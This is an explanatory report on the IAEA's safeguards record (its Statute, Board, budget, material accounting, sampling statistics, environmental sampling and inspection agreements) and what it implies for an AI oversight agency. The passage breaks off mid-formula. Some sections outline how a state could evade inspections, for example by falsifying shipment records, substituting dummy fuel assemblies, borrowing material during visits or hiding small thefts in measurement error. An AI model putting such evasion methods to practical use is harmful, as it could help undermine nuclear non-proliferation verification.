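# The IAEA's record on safeguards, nuclear energy and detecting violations, and its lessons for an AI agency

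## What is the IAEA, and what was it set up to do?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, or "the Agency") is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, founded in 1957, with about 180 member states. It helps countries use nuclear technology for electricity, medicine, farming and industry, and it sends inspectors to check that states which have renounced nuclear weapons are not making them. This second job is called safeguards, and it consists of the accounting, inspection and monitoring that show whether nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. Since 2023, the IAEA has been the example people most often cite when they propose an international body to oversee advanced artificial intelligence, though they disagree sharply about how well it has done.

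In May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, cited the IAEA's creation before the US Senate as a precedent for regulating technology, as the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich recounts in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. OpenAI's leadership called in the same month for "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. Mike Watson replied in a June 2023 opinion piece, *IAEA AI model has already failed*, that if the people who fear AI are right and this is their remedy, "then we're already doomed". Haydn Belfield (2024) rejected the charge of failure in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He wrote that most assessments find the Agency "remarkably successful" at getting states to agree on safeguards, at spreading nuclear energy and at watching for violations. An agency could do well at one of these tasks and badly at another.

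Belfield's only source for "most assessments" is a literature review by Maas and Villalobos (2023), *International AI Institutions*, which does not contain them. The review sorts proposals for AI bodies into seven institutional models and lists examples, proposals and criticisms under each. The Agency is its most prominent example of a body that enforces restrictions. The criticisms mostly concern whether inspectors could safeguard AI systems as they do nuclear material, or whether states would ever agree to such intrusive oversight. One criticism concerns the Agency's history: it acquired its powers slowly, with a first safeguards document in 1961, a leading role in non-proliferation from 1968 and wider rights of verification only in 1997. But in discussing the seven models, Maas and Villalobos never grade how well the Agency has promoted nuclear energy or caught violators. In their suggestions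 for further research, they acknowledge that they described the models "without always making an assessment" of weaknesses or effectiveness. Belfield may still be right, but his claim needs other evidence.

Some sceptics of the AI analogy also praise the Agency's record. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, reject the analogy outright but call the Agency "extraordinarily successful in its safeguarding", with Iraq in the late 1980s as the exception. They add that its discoveries helped to reverse states' behaviour everywhere but in North Korea, though they give no tally of cases to support their praise. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, credits safeguards with giving confidence that safeguarded materials do not go to weapons. That confidence does not cover material that a state never showed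 to an inspector, which can also be used to build a weapon.

### Atoms for Peace

President Eisenhower proposed the Agency to the United Nations in December 1953, in his Atoms for Peace speech. The Soviet Union had already tested nuclear weapons, and American secrecy was clearly not going to stop the technology from spreading. Eisenhower suggested that the nuclear powers give part of their uranium and fissionable material to an international agency, which would store it, guard it and make it available for peaceful work. In a line that Afina and Lewis quote, he hoped that splitting the atom "may lead to the unifying of the entire divided world".

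The trouble with the plan was that civil plants can make the material for a bomb, which takes some kilograms of plutonium or some tens of kilograms of highly enriched uranium. In natural uranium, only about seven atoms in a thousand are U-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest are U-238. Most power reactors use fuel with 3 to 5 per cent U-235, while weapons designers want about 90 per cent. The same centrifuges can produce both, by spinning uranium as a gas so that the heavier atoms drift outwards. Most of the work comes early. Starting with a thousand atoms of natural uranium, an ideal plant has to remove some 825 atoms of U-238 to reach 4 per cent U-235, and fewer than 170 more to reach 90 per cent. Uranium counts as "highly enriched" from 20 per cent, by which point most of the work has been done. Plutonium forms in any uranium-fuelled reactor,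 whatever the reactor is for, as some of the U-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons. A reprocessing plant can then dissolve the spent fuel in acid and separate the plutonium chemically, for new fuel or for a bomb.

The founders knew that an agency that gave out reactors and fuel would therefore be giving out part of the means to make weapons. But they also had something to control, because nobody can make a nuclear weapon without these materials. Afina and Lewis point out that even tiny traces of them leave signatures that inspectors can measure.

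### The Statute

The IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute, opened for signature in October 1956 and came into force the following July. Eighteen states had to ratify it first, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Parts of it still describe the bank of nuclear material that Eisenhower had proposed. Members may deposit fissionable material in the Agency's depots, and the Agency must protect it against sabotage and "forcible seizure" and distribute it so that no one region holds too much. These provisions were little used because supplier countries preferred to deal directly with their customers, but the statement of purpose in Article II lasted.

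Article II requires the Agency to try to speed up and widen atomic energy's contribution to "peace, health and prosperity". It also requires the Agency to ensure, "so far as it is able", that the assistance it gives or supervises does not "further any military purpose". People who write about AI governance call this the dual mandate, because one organisation both promotes a technology and polices its misuse. The Agency has both duties in law, but whether they conflict in practice is a separate question. Belfield wants an AI agency to have the same dual mandate, and his draft of that mandate keeps the phrase "so far as it is able".

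That phrase matters when judging whether the Agency has succeeded or failed. The founders promised only an effort within the Agency's means, which depend on what states will allow and pay for, and did not guarantee that nuclear technology would stay peaceful. The sentence also covers only assistance that comes from the Agency or passes under its supervision, so it leaves out whatever a state builds by itself. Article III widens the scope a little. It lets the Agency apply safeguards to a deal between countries, or to any of a state's own nuclear activities, but only if the parties or the state ask. The same article binds the Agency to act "with due observance of the sovereign rights of States". However, "any military purpose" covers more than bombs, and would include a reactor for a submarine.

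### Who decides and who inspects

Under the IAEA Statute, all members meet once a year in the General Conference, where each has one vote. The Conference admits new members, elects most of the Board of Governors and approves the budget by a two-thirds majority. If it rejects the budget, it can only return it to the Board with recommendations. The Conference may discuss anything within the Agency's remit, but it does not decide whether a state has broken its safeguards agreement.

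The Board of Governors, which has 35 member states, makes that decision. The outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced member from any region not represented among the ten. The Conference elects another twenty-two, taking regional balance into account. The main nuclear powers therefore have seats that are permanent in practice, but no veto. The Board decides most questions by simple majority, so it can find against a state even if the United States, Russia or China objects. It must then call on the state to correct the violation, and report the matter to all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. If the state does nothing, the Board can cut off assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment. On the Board's recommendation, the Conference can also suspend a persistent violator's rights of membership.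 These penalties have much less effect on a state with its own uranium and engineers than on one that relies on the Agency's help. Binding sanctions and the use of force are matters for the Security Council, where the five permanent members do have vetoes.

The Director General, currently Rafael Grossi, heads the staff for a four-year term under the authority of the Board. Neither he nor his staff may take instructions from any government. If inspectors report non-compliance to him, the Statute requires him to pass the report to the Board, and he has no power to make the formal finding himself. He still has informal influence, because his reports provide most of the information available to the Board.

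Article XII gives IAEA inspectors access "at all times to all places and data", and to any person whose work involves the items under safeguards, but only as far as necessary to account for the nuclear material and check that the state is keeping its undertakings. The article covers only the Agency's own projects and arrangements where the parties have requested safeguards, so it does not give inspectors a general right to search a country. The Agency chooses inspectors after consulting the state, whose officials may accompany them as long as they cause no delay. The agreement with each state determines what inspectors do once inside.

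### How the NPT changed the job

In its first decade, the Agency inspected only particular items, such as a reactor or a shipment of fuel, so a country could have one plant under safeguards and another that no inspector had ever entered. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970, member states without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and agreed to accept the Agency's safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. In return, the treaty recognised their right to civil nuclear technology, the more advanced members promised to help them with it, and the nuclear powers committed to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

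This did not require amending the Statute, which already allowed safeguards on any of a state's activities "at the request of a State". The NPT in effect obliged its non-nuclear members to make that request. An organisation designed to provide assistance and monitor its use therefore became the inspectorate for a treaty it did not write. The inspections also had a narrower purpose under the NPT, which was to keep nuclear material out of nuclear weapons and other explosive devices, whereas the Statute banned every military use.

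The other parties to the bargain are the five nuclear-weapon states, which the treaty defines as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. The negotiators based the definition on the arsenals that already existed, since none of the five would disarm in exchange for a treaty and the urgent aim was to prevent a sixth. As nuclear-weapon states, the five have no duty under the NPT to accept inspection, though each has volunteered some civil plants for it. Whether they have a right to keep their weapons is more contentious. The treaty sets no date for giving them up, but many other members consider the promised disarmament negotiations long overdue.

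### Money

The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* puts the regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million and total resources at €759 million, including the voluntary contributions that pay for much of the technical aid. Nearly all of the regular budget comes from compulsory dues. The draft scale in the IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) divides €439.0 million among 180 members, counting one dollar as one euro. Safeguards account for €172.4 million of that, or 39 per cent. The rest pays for the agency's other work, from nuclear safety and power to administration.

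Dues follow the United Nations scale with some adjustments. The largest contributor, the United States, has a base rate of 25 per cent, against 22 per cent at the UN. The Agency has almost finished phasing out a discount on many poorer members' share of safeguards costs, and 32 states pay extra to cover what remains. In *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, a September 2026 column in The Korea Times, John Carlson and John Tilemann put the combined share of the United States and China at 45 per cent and write that both have increasingly failed to pay on time. Tilemann was chief of staff to two Directors General, so this is something of an insider's complaint, but others have made the first part of it for years. The big Western contributors have long held the budget to "zero nominal growth", which means it stays the same each year while inflation reduces its value.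 Meanwhile, the Agency has taken on more members and harder inspections. Voluntary contributions have filled part of the gap, but Carlson and Tilemann worry that they give donors too much say.

Late payment has brought the Agency close to running out of cash more than once. In September 2023, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns*, Director General Grossi did not know whether he could pay salaries a month later. In November 2025 the EU (2025), whose own members had all paid, repeated his warning to the Board of a "serious liquidity situation". The following May the EU (2026) put unpaid dues at €124.2 million, nearly a third of the 2025 assessment, and called the increase unprecedented. By June Grossi was telling the Board that he could cover operations only until mid-August. The EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026)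 statement records that more than half the members, including some of the largest contributors, had not yet paid for the year. The Secretariat has proposed a larger cash reserve, equal to one-twelfth of the regular budget, and the EU supports it. That would be about €37 million, enough for a month's spending but less than a third of the unpaid dues.

The only penalty for not paying dues is the loss of a vote, which under the IAEA Statute applies once a member owes two full years' worth. Carlson and Tilemann think this has been enough so far to prevent prolonged default. The penalty does little to discourage late payment. A member assessed at 25 per cent of the budget could owe around €220 million, almost half of one year's total, and still vote.

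## How do inspectors check that nuclear material has not been diverted?

The IAEA made more than 3,000 inspections and other verification visits in 2024, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and smaller locations, according to its summary of its annual safeguards statement. Sada Elbalad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news report on the next statement, gives nearly 3,000 visits and more than 1,400 places for 2025. Nuclear Engineering International quotes the head of the safeguards department, Massimo Aparo, as saying that inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023. That comes to about five days a visit, or eleven days a year for the average site. Some plants that handle plutonium have inspectors present much more often, but most sites have no inspector on most days. Inspectors therefore need methods for working out afterwards what happened while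 they were away.

### How much, and how soon

Inspectors cannot look for every missing gram, so the Agency plans around a threshold called the significant quantity. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines it as roughly the amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg, and the threshold is higher to allow for the material a state would lose in converting and machining the metal. Critics have long argued that a skilled designer could build a bomb with less. For uranium, the Agency counts only the U-235, and the threshold is 25 kg in highly enriched uranium and 75 kg in low-enriched or natural uranium, which would need further enrichment.

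Inspectors also have to detect a loss early enough for somebody to act on it. The Agency estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into the metal parts of a bomb, and sets its detection goals with those times in mind. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman 2005) gives the goals as one month, three months and one year. Edwin Lyman, who works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, is a critic of safeguards, but these are the Agency's own standard targets.

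| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of U-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of U-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

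The conversion times assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs, and they exclude transport and final assembly. Still, a well-prepared state that held highly enriched uranium metal could finish the metal parts for a weapon within ten days, between two monthly inspections, even if both took place on schedule.

The goals are planning targets for the Agency, and a missed goal does not in itself put a state in breach. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that in July 2025, after Israeli and American attacks on Iran's nuclear plants, the Agency reminded Iran that a check of its highly enriched uranium was overdue under the one-month goal. By November, inspectors had gone five months without access to the material. The longer inspectors lack access, the less the Agency can say about whether the material is still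 where the state declared it.

### A year at a fuel factory

A factory that makes fuel for power reactors receives low-enriched uranium in steel cylinders, as a compound with fluorine. It converts the compound to powder, presses the powder into pellets, loads the pellets into metal rods and bundles the rods into assemblies. If the uranium contains 4 per cent U-235, a significant quantity is nearly 1.9 tonnes of uranium.

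The Agency's work starts before the plant is built. The state fills in a design questionnaire that covers the layout, the amounts and forms of nuclear material, the routes it will take through the building and how the operator will keep accounts. States could originally leave this until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, but the current rule calls for preliminary information as soon as the state decides to build. Inspectors visit during and after construction to compare the building with the drawings, because material could be removed through an extra pipe or door. They also divide the plant into accounting areas, choose where to take measurements and place cameras, and list the equipment the plant needs to run.

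Once production begins, the operator keeps a ledger of all nuclear material that enters, leaves or goes to waste, and the state sends accounting reports based on it to the IAEA. Inspectors check the ledger against the reports, and they check each shipment against the receiving plant's records.

Seals and cameras monitor nuclear material between inspectors' visits. After inspectors have measured a cylinder or a storage vault, they close it with a seal that nobody can open without leaving a mark. If the seal is intact at the next visit, they can rely on the earlier measurement. In 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the Agency verified more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras. Inspectors had to send the older metal seals to headquarters for examination, but they can check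 the newer type on the spot. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) puts the reliability of its digital cameras, electronic seals and other field instruments above 99.9 per cent. Many of these instruments transmit data to Vienna or a regional office. At seven Canadian facilities, inspectors now use image-recognition software to review camera footage faster.

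The Agency calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". If a camera stops recording or a state removes the seals, inspectors have to determine again how much material is there, and they may never learn what happened during the gap.

About once a year, the operator stops production, clears out the machines and lists all the nuclear material on site. Inspectors count the cylinders, rods and assemblies against this list and pick some to measure. They weigh containers and hold a gamma-ray detector against the container wall to estimate the enrichment of the uranium inside. They also take small samples of powder and pellets for chemical analysis, usually at the Agency's laboratory in Seibersdorf, near Vienna. The quick measurements are enough to tell uranium from lead, but detecting a shortfall of a fraction of a per cent requires laboratory analysis. Spent fuel is too radioactive to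 approach and sits under several metres of water, which it causes to glow a faint blue. Inspectors use the pattern of the glow to tell real assemblies from dummies. The Agency has recently approved a floating robot that does this while exposing staff to less radiation.

The last step is a sum:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

Suppose the factory began the year with 50 tonnes of uranium, received 500, shipped 495 and had 54.9 at the end. A tenth of a tonne is unaccounted for. At 4 per cent enrichment, it contains 4 kg of U-235, far below the significant quantity of 75 kg. Some discrepancy is normal because powder sticks to equipment, scales drift, and nobody can measure exactly how much uranium is in a drum of dirty rags. The Agency's statisticians evaluate the material balance of every plant that handles more than one significant quantity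 of loose material, and check whether measurement error could explain the difference.

The IAEA's glossary lists ways a state could try to evade these checks and divert its own material. It could overstate what a plant shipped or discarded, so that the records match the smaller amount left. It could replace fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrow material from another plant during an inspection. Independent measurements increase the risk that false entries and dummies will be detected, and inspections at short notice or at several plants at once make borrowing riskier. A state could also take so little at a time that measurement error hides the loss. Seals on finished items would not reveal this, because the material is removed before the items are made.

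### How many containers to check

Measuring every item would take too long, so inspectors measure a random sample. The number of items they need to measure depends on how many a diverter would have to empty to collect a significant quantity of nuclear material.

Say that a store has N containers and that d of them must be missing or empty for a significant quantity to be gone. An inspector who checks n containers at random has about a 1 − n/N chance of passing over any particular empty one. The chance of passing over all d is therefore about (1 − n/N) multiplied by itself d times. If the Agency is willing to accept a chance β of missing the diversion, it sets that product equal to β and solves for n:

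*n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))*

Suppose a store holds 300 containers, each with 2 kg of plutonium. A diverter would need four of them to reach 8 kg, so d is 4. For a 90 per cent chance of detection, β is 0.1 and n is about 132, so inspectors would have to check almost half the containers. A 50 per cent chance requires only 48 checks, so the choice of detection probability greatly affects the cost of inspections. The glossary uses 50 per cent as an example for a check on fresh fuel.

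A diverter could instead take a little from many containers. To collect 8 kg by removing a tenth of the contents of each, he would have to tamper with 40 containers. Inspectors would then have the same 90 per cent chance of detection with 17 random checks, provided that their instrument can detect a shortfall of 200 grams. If he spread the theft evenly over all 300, each container would be about 27 grams short, and checking any one would reveal the theft if the inspector could measure to about 1 per cent. Inspectors therefore combine many quick checks for missing or empty containers with fewer accurate ones for partial losses and a handful of laboratory analyses. The calculation holds only if the operator cannot predict which containers they will pick.

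### When the error is larger than a bomb

This accounting is weakest at large plants that handle plutonium as a liquid or powder. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from spent fuel with an overall measurement error of 1 per cent, which was the Agency's international standard for reprocessing plants when Lyman wrote, the standard error of the annual balance is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Even if nobody takes any plutonium, the material unaccounted for will be more than 80 kg above or below zero in about one year out of three.

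The Agency has to decide how large a shortfall should raise an alarm. To keep false alarms to 5 per cent, it would have to set the level at about 1.65 standard errors, or 132 kg. But if a state diverted exactly 132 kg, the alarm would go off only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to make the loss look smaller as larger. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, the loss would have to be another 1.65 standard errors larger, for a total of about 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities. Diverting a single significant quantity would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5 per cent to about 6.

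Lyman reports that Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same calculation in 1990 for Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, which was still being planned, and got 246 kg. The Agency once used the formula to set a relaxed target based on what a plant's instruments could detect, but it had dropped that target from its criteria by 1991. Some people saw this as a move to a stricter standard, while Lyman suspects that the Agency wanted to hide how poor the measurements were.

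Lyman also collected cases of real discrepancies that took years to explain. At a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, powder built up inside the sealed workstations from 1988. By 1994 the plant could not account for some 69 kg of plutonium. The operator had instruments to measure the plutonium in place, but their uncertainty of about 15 per cent meant that the Agency could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity. Inspectors wanted the operator to cut the equipment open, but it refused until an American campaign group made the dispute public. It then spent $100 million removing and replacing the workstations, and in November 1996 it announced that the unexplained amount was below 10 kg. In 2003 Japan admitted that the nearby reprocessing plant had measured a cumulative 206 kg less plutonium than should have arrived in spent fuel. It later attributed most of this to waste and radioactive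 decay, leaving 59 kg unexplained.

Nothing in either case suggests that Japan diverted plutonium, but for years inspectors could not have told its operators' records apart from those of a careful thief.

Miller and others proposed balancing the books more often so that inspectors could detect smaller losses. If the same plant closed its accounts every week over a 50-week year, only 160 kg would pass through in each period. One per cent of that is 1.6 kg, so the loss that inspectors could reliably detect would fall to about 5 kg, which is less than a significant quantity. A full physical count takes about a week at a large plant, so operators cannot do one every week. They instead estimate the plutonium in the tanks and pipes while the plant is running, a method known as near-real-time accountancy. Engineers add process monitoring, which uses sensors to track tank levels, flows and densities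 continuously. A diverter would then have to falsify those readings as well as the accounts, and get the plutonium past cameras and radiation detectors at the exits.

This works much better against a sudden theft than against a slow one. A state that took 8 kg over a year would need only 160 grams a week, far too little to show up in any weekly balance. Inspectors can add the weeks together. If the measurement errors are random, they partly cancel, and the detectable loss over the year is about 37 kg. If they come from one badly calibrated instrument that always reads 1 per cent high, they add up, and the detectable loss is again 264 kg. Fifty tests a year with a 5 per cent false alarm rate would also produce two or three false alarms, and somebody would have to investigate each one. These sums also leave out the error in estimating what is in the pipes.

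Experience at the Thorp reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England is discouraging. In 2001, its operator and Euratom, the European safeguards authority that inspected it, claimed that near-real-time accountancy was "fully operational" there. A pipe later leaked for about nine months before anyone found out in 2005, and by then about 190 kg of dissolved plutonium lay on the floor of a sealed cell. The plant's safeguards accountants found the first sign of trouble, before the safety instruments detected it, but the accounts took eight months to show a loss of more than 20 significant quantities, even though nobody was trying to hide it.

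Lyman concludes that nobody should run such plants unless inspectors can reliably detect every significant diversion. His evidence is twenty years old, and instruments have improved since. The fuel plant that Japan is building at Rokkasho will have unattended measuring systems throughout. His calculation also covers only the accounts, and a diverter would have to defeat the cameras, seals and process monitors too. However, the probability that those measures would reveal a diversion is much harder to estimate. The engineers who designed the safeguards for the Rokkasho reprocessing plant named "open and full cooperation" with the operator and the state as the main condition of success, and inspectors could not expect that from a state that was stealing plutonium. It is therefore unproven that the Agency would detect the loss of one bomb's worth from a large plutonium plant in time. The problem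 is much smaller for reactors, where the fuel comes in assemblies that inspectors can count.

### Material that nobody declared

Even perfect accounts would miss a secret enrichment plant that ran on uranium from an undeclared mine. The Agency needs other evidence to find such a plant. Much of its authority to collect that evidence comes from the Additional Protocol, a further, voluntary agreement introduced in 1997 after inspectors had discovered secret work in countries already under safeguards.

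The most powerful technique is environmental sampling. An inspector wipes a cotton cloth across a bench, a door frame or a ventilation duct, and a laboratory searches the cloth for particles of uranium or plutonium too small to see. Enrichment plants and laboratories shed such particles, which are very hard to clean away completely. The analysts then measure the isotopes in individual particles. If a plant has declared uranium of no more than 5 per cent enrichment and one particle is 60 per cent U-235, the state has to explain where it came from. Laboratories are also learning to estimate when the uranium in a particle was last purified by measuring the decay products that have built up since. The Agency shares the work among its own laboratories and a network of others, 26 in all, in countries that include the United States, Russia and China, and tests them against each other. Using laboratories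 in rival countries makes it harder for a state to dismiss a result as the work of its enemies.

Sampling works only if inspectors can get into the right building, and a particle they find there may have arrived on second-hand equipment. A particle can still be strong evidence. In his 2025 *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, Grossi reported that samples inspectors took in 2019 and 2020 at three undeclared locations in Iran contained man-made uranium particles.

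Ordinary inspections take place at declared plants and concentrate on declared material. The Additional Protocol adds a right called complementary access, which lets inspectors visit other buildings on a nuclear site, mines, closed facilities and, where they need to resolve a question, places with no declared nuclear role. The usual notice is 24 hours, or two hours for a building on a site where inspectors are already working, which is too little time to dismantle a row of centrifuges. Inspectors can use this access only to resolve a question or inconsistency, or to check that a site holds nothing undeclared, and the state can shield commercial or security secrets during the visit.

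Most of the clues inspectors use to decide where to go come from desk work in Vienna. The Agency bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images in 2025, according to Xinhua. Some come from radar satellites, which work through cloud and in the dark. Analysts use the images to look for new buildings, unusual security fences, or traffic at a plant that is supposed to be closed. They also read scientific papers, company websites and news reports, now using machine-learning software to sort them, and compare them with what the state has declared. Under the protocol, states report exports of equipment such as centrifuge components, so analysts can ask why a country with no declared enrichment plant has been buying them.

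None of this gives inspectors a probability of detection comparable to the 95 per cent in the accounting formula. They can calculate the chance of finding four empty containers among 300 because they know there are 300 containers, but nobody has a list of every building where a state might hide a workshop. A small centrifuge plant looks like any other light industrial building from above. Lyman notes that the Agency's head of safeguards had conceded that even the Additional Protocol could not ensure that every hidden activity would be found.

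### A plan for each state

Until the early 2000s, the Agency decided how often to inspect a plant based mainly on the plant's type and the material in it. Under criteria it drew up between 1988 and 1995, the Agency assumed that any state might have a secret workshop ready to turn diverted material into bomb parts. It therefore treated a reactor the same way in every country and spent much of its effort on countries with large civil nuclear industries, whatever else inspectors knew about them.

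The Agency now writes a separate plan for each state, under what it calls the state-level concept. Analysts first map the routes by which the state could acquire one significant quantity of weapons-usable metal. In one of the glossary's examples, the state takes spent fuel from a declared store, secretly separates the plutonium at a declared facility and converts it to metal at a hidden site. The analysts then estimate how long each route would take, given the state's industry and know-how, and class it as near-term (up to two years), medium-term (two to five) or long-term (five or more). Experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped the Agency define a standard model of a hidden plant, so that different groups of analysts would reach similar estimates.

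The Agency aims for a higher chance of detection on faster routes and for more sensitive material. The analysts spread that target over the steps of the route and choose inspections, samples and satellite images to meet it. On the example route, the Agency might count the spent fuel more often, take swipe samples at the facility or watch for purchases of the equipment needed to make plutonium metal. Inspectors need to notice only one of the steps that a state has to complete, so a strong check on one step can make up for a weak check on another. This is the main advantage of looking at the whole country.

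Six factors shape the plan, including the state's nuclear capabilities, the quality of its own accounting and how well it has cooperated. They do not include whether its leaders want a bomb, because the analysis covers only what the country could do technically. Leaving out intentions helps the Agency defend itself against charges of bias, but it also means that a trusted country with an advanced industry can attract more attention than a hostile one that would need six years to build a weapon.

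By June 2025 the Agency had applied the latest version of its method to 45 states. For nearly all of them, the expected number of visits stayed the same or fell. The IAEA presents this as a gain in efficiency, and it may be one, since inspectors can stop repeating checks that add little. But an agency short of money would also hope to find that it needs no more visits. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the gain is real, because the plans are internal documents and the teams that review them come from the same department.

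### What the Agency concludes

Every year the Agency draws a conclusion about each country, and its wording depends on how much inspectors were able to examine. The strongest, called the broader conclusion, is that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities. The Agency can draw it only for countries with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all their nuclear material, and an Additional Protocol. It must also have found no sign that the country diverted declared material, misused declared plants, or had undeclared nuclear material or activities anywhere on its territory. The Agency first drew this conclusion in 1999.

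The broader conclusion rests on finding no signs of a violation after a thorough search, which is weaker than proof that there was none. How much weaker depends on the quality of the search, which nobody can quantify for hidden sites. The conclusion also lasts for only one year at a time. In a June statement to the Board, the EU (2026) regretted that Ukraine had again not received it for 2025. The Agency had found nothing in Ukraine to suggest proliferation, but it could not verify some of the declared material because of conditions outside Ukraine's control.

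A state that obtains the broader conclusion also gets lighter inspections. Diverted low-enriched uranium or spent fuel cannot be used in a bomb until a secret plant has processed it, so if the Agency is confident that no such plant exists, it can allow more time to detect a diversion and inspect less often. Lyman objected to this in 2005 and thought the Agency should improve its basic accounting before relaxing it. If the Agency has overlooked a secret plant, it will also be checking the declared material less closely, which makes it more likely to miss a diversion.

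For 2025, 75 countries received the broader conclusion, the same number as for 2024. Another 63 had the necessary agreements, but the Agency was still evaluating whether they had anything undeclared, so it could conclude only that their declared material had stayed in peaceful use. The Agency is not accusing these countries of hiding anything, since the evaluation can take many years and a country may be in this group simply because it has not finished answering questions. For a further 32 countries, the Agency also reached a conclusion only about declared material, because they had no Additional Protocol in force to give inspectors the wider access needed to conclude more. Eleven countries received no conclusion at all. They have little or no nuclear material and still use an old form of the small quantities protocol, which suspends most safeguards duties, including the duty to submit a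 first inventory for inspectors to check.

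## How did states come to agree on safeguards, and who is still outside?

Those eleven countries can keep the old protocol because a safeguards agreement is a treaty between one state and the Agency, and neither can change it alone. When the Board of Governors approves a stricter standard text, that text binds only the states that sign it. Governments have accepted inspection in stages since 1961, and many have accepted only the earlier stages.

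### From small reactors to whole industries

The Statute gave the Agency the power to apply safeguards but did not specify the procedures. The Agency needed them in 1958, when Japan asked for three tonnes of natural uranium for a research reactor and there were no standing rules for checking how Japan used it. Many developing countries suspected that inspections were a way for the great powers to ration nuclear technology. Homi Bhabha, who ran India's nuclear programme, argued that inspectors would visit only the countries that needed help, while those that could build everything themselves would escape inspection. The Soviet Union, which supplied reactors to its partners without inspections, called safeguards an attack on sovereignty.

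The General Conference voted on draft safeguards rules in 1960. The IAEA's roll call lists 43 countries in favour, including Israel, Pakistan and South Africa, which all later built nuclear weapons. India, Indonesia, Iraq and the Soviet Union's allies were among those against. The Board approved the rules in January 1961, but only for reactors producing less than 100 megawatts of heat, which covered research reactors but not full-sized power stations. The first inspection took place in 1962, five years after the Agency's founding, according to *Inspectors for Peace*, the Arms Control Association's review of Röhrlich's history of the Agency.

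The Soviet Union dropped its opposition to safeguards in 1963 and backed an extension of the rules to large reactors, which the Board completed early the next year. Historians usually attribute the change to better relations with Washington after the Cuban missile crisis, Moscow's split with China after helping it towards a bomb, and Soviet leaders' fear that West Germany would want one too. Those leaders still did not want foreign inspectors on their own territory. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the superpowers could not agree in 1963 on how many on-site inspections a complete ban on nuclear tests would need, so they banned only the kinds of test they could monitor from a distance.

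With both superpowers in favour, the Board replaced the 1961 rules in 1965 with a system known by its document number, INFCIRC/66. It covered reactors of any size, and the Board added reprocessing plants in 1966 and fuel factories in 1968. Safeguards under this system follow the material, so if a safeguarded reactor produces plutonium, the plutonium comes under safeguards too, and so does the next plant that uses it. States still chose which plants to submit, and usually submitted one because a supplier insisted. The United States gave the Agency much of its early work by handing over inspections it had been doing itself under deals with individual customers.

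At first, few diplomats thought safeguards could stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but within about a decade the subject moved from the margins of nuclear diplomacy to its centre (Röhrlich, 2018, *Negotiating Verification*). Other members noticed the shift and realised that nuclear help came with conditions, according to a Toynbee Prize Foundation article (2024) on Röhrlich's book. The article quotes her judgement that the founders "had neither envisioned, nor explicitly excluded" a worldwide role for the Agency in non-proliferation.

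### The comprehensive agreement

The NPT gave the Agency that role in 1970. The IAEA explained at the time that it could not simply reuse the 1965 rules, which applied to individual installations or given quantities of material. The treaty required talks on the new agreements to begin within 180 days of its entry into force, and each agreement to take effect within 18 months of the start of talks. *The Negotiation of the IAEA-EURATOM NPT Safeguards Arrangements in Western Europe* (Howlett, 1990) dates the Board's Safeguards Committee to May 1970. By the following March, its members had agreed on a model text, INFCIRC/153, which is still the basis of every comprehensive safeguards agreement.

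The hardest bargaining was with allies of the United States. West Germany and Japan had advanced nuclear industries and hoped to export reactors. They worried that inspectors would leak their commercial secrets and that competitors in the weapon states would have no inspectors at all. To meet the complaint about competitors, the United States and Britain had already offered in 1967 to open civil plants of their own. In the committee, the industrial countries won several limits on what inspectors could do:

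- On routine visits, inspectors may go only to agreed "strategic points" where they can measure the flow of material, and may not roam the plant.
- The Agency has to make use of the state's own accounting system and avoid hampering the industry's development.
- A state can reject individual inspectors.
- Each plant has a yearly ceiling on routine inspection.

For a reactor the ceiling is 50 person-days. For a plant that handles plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, the formula is

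*maximum person-days per year = 30 × √E*

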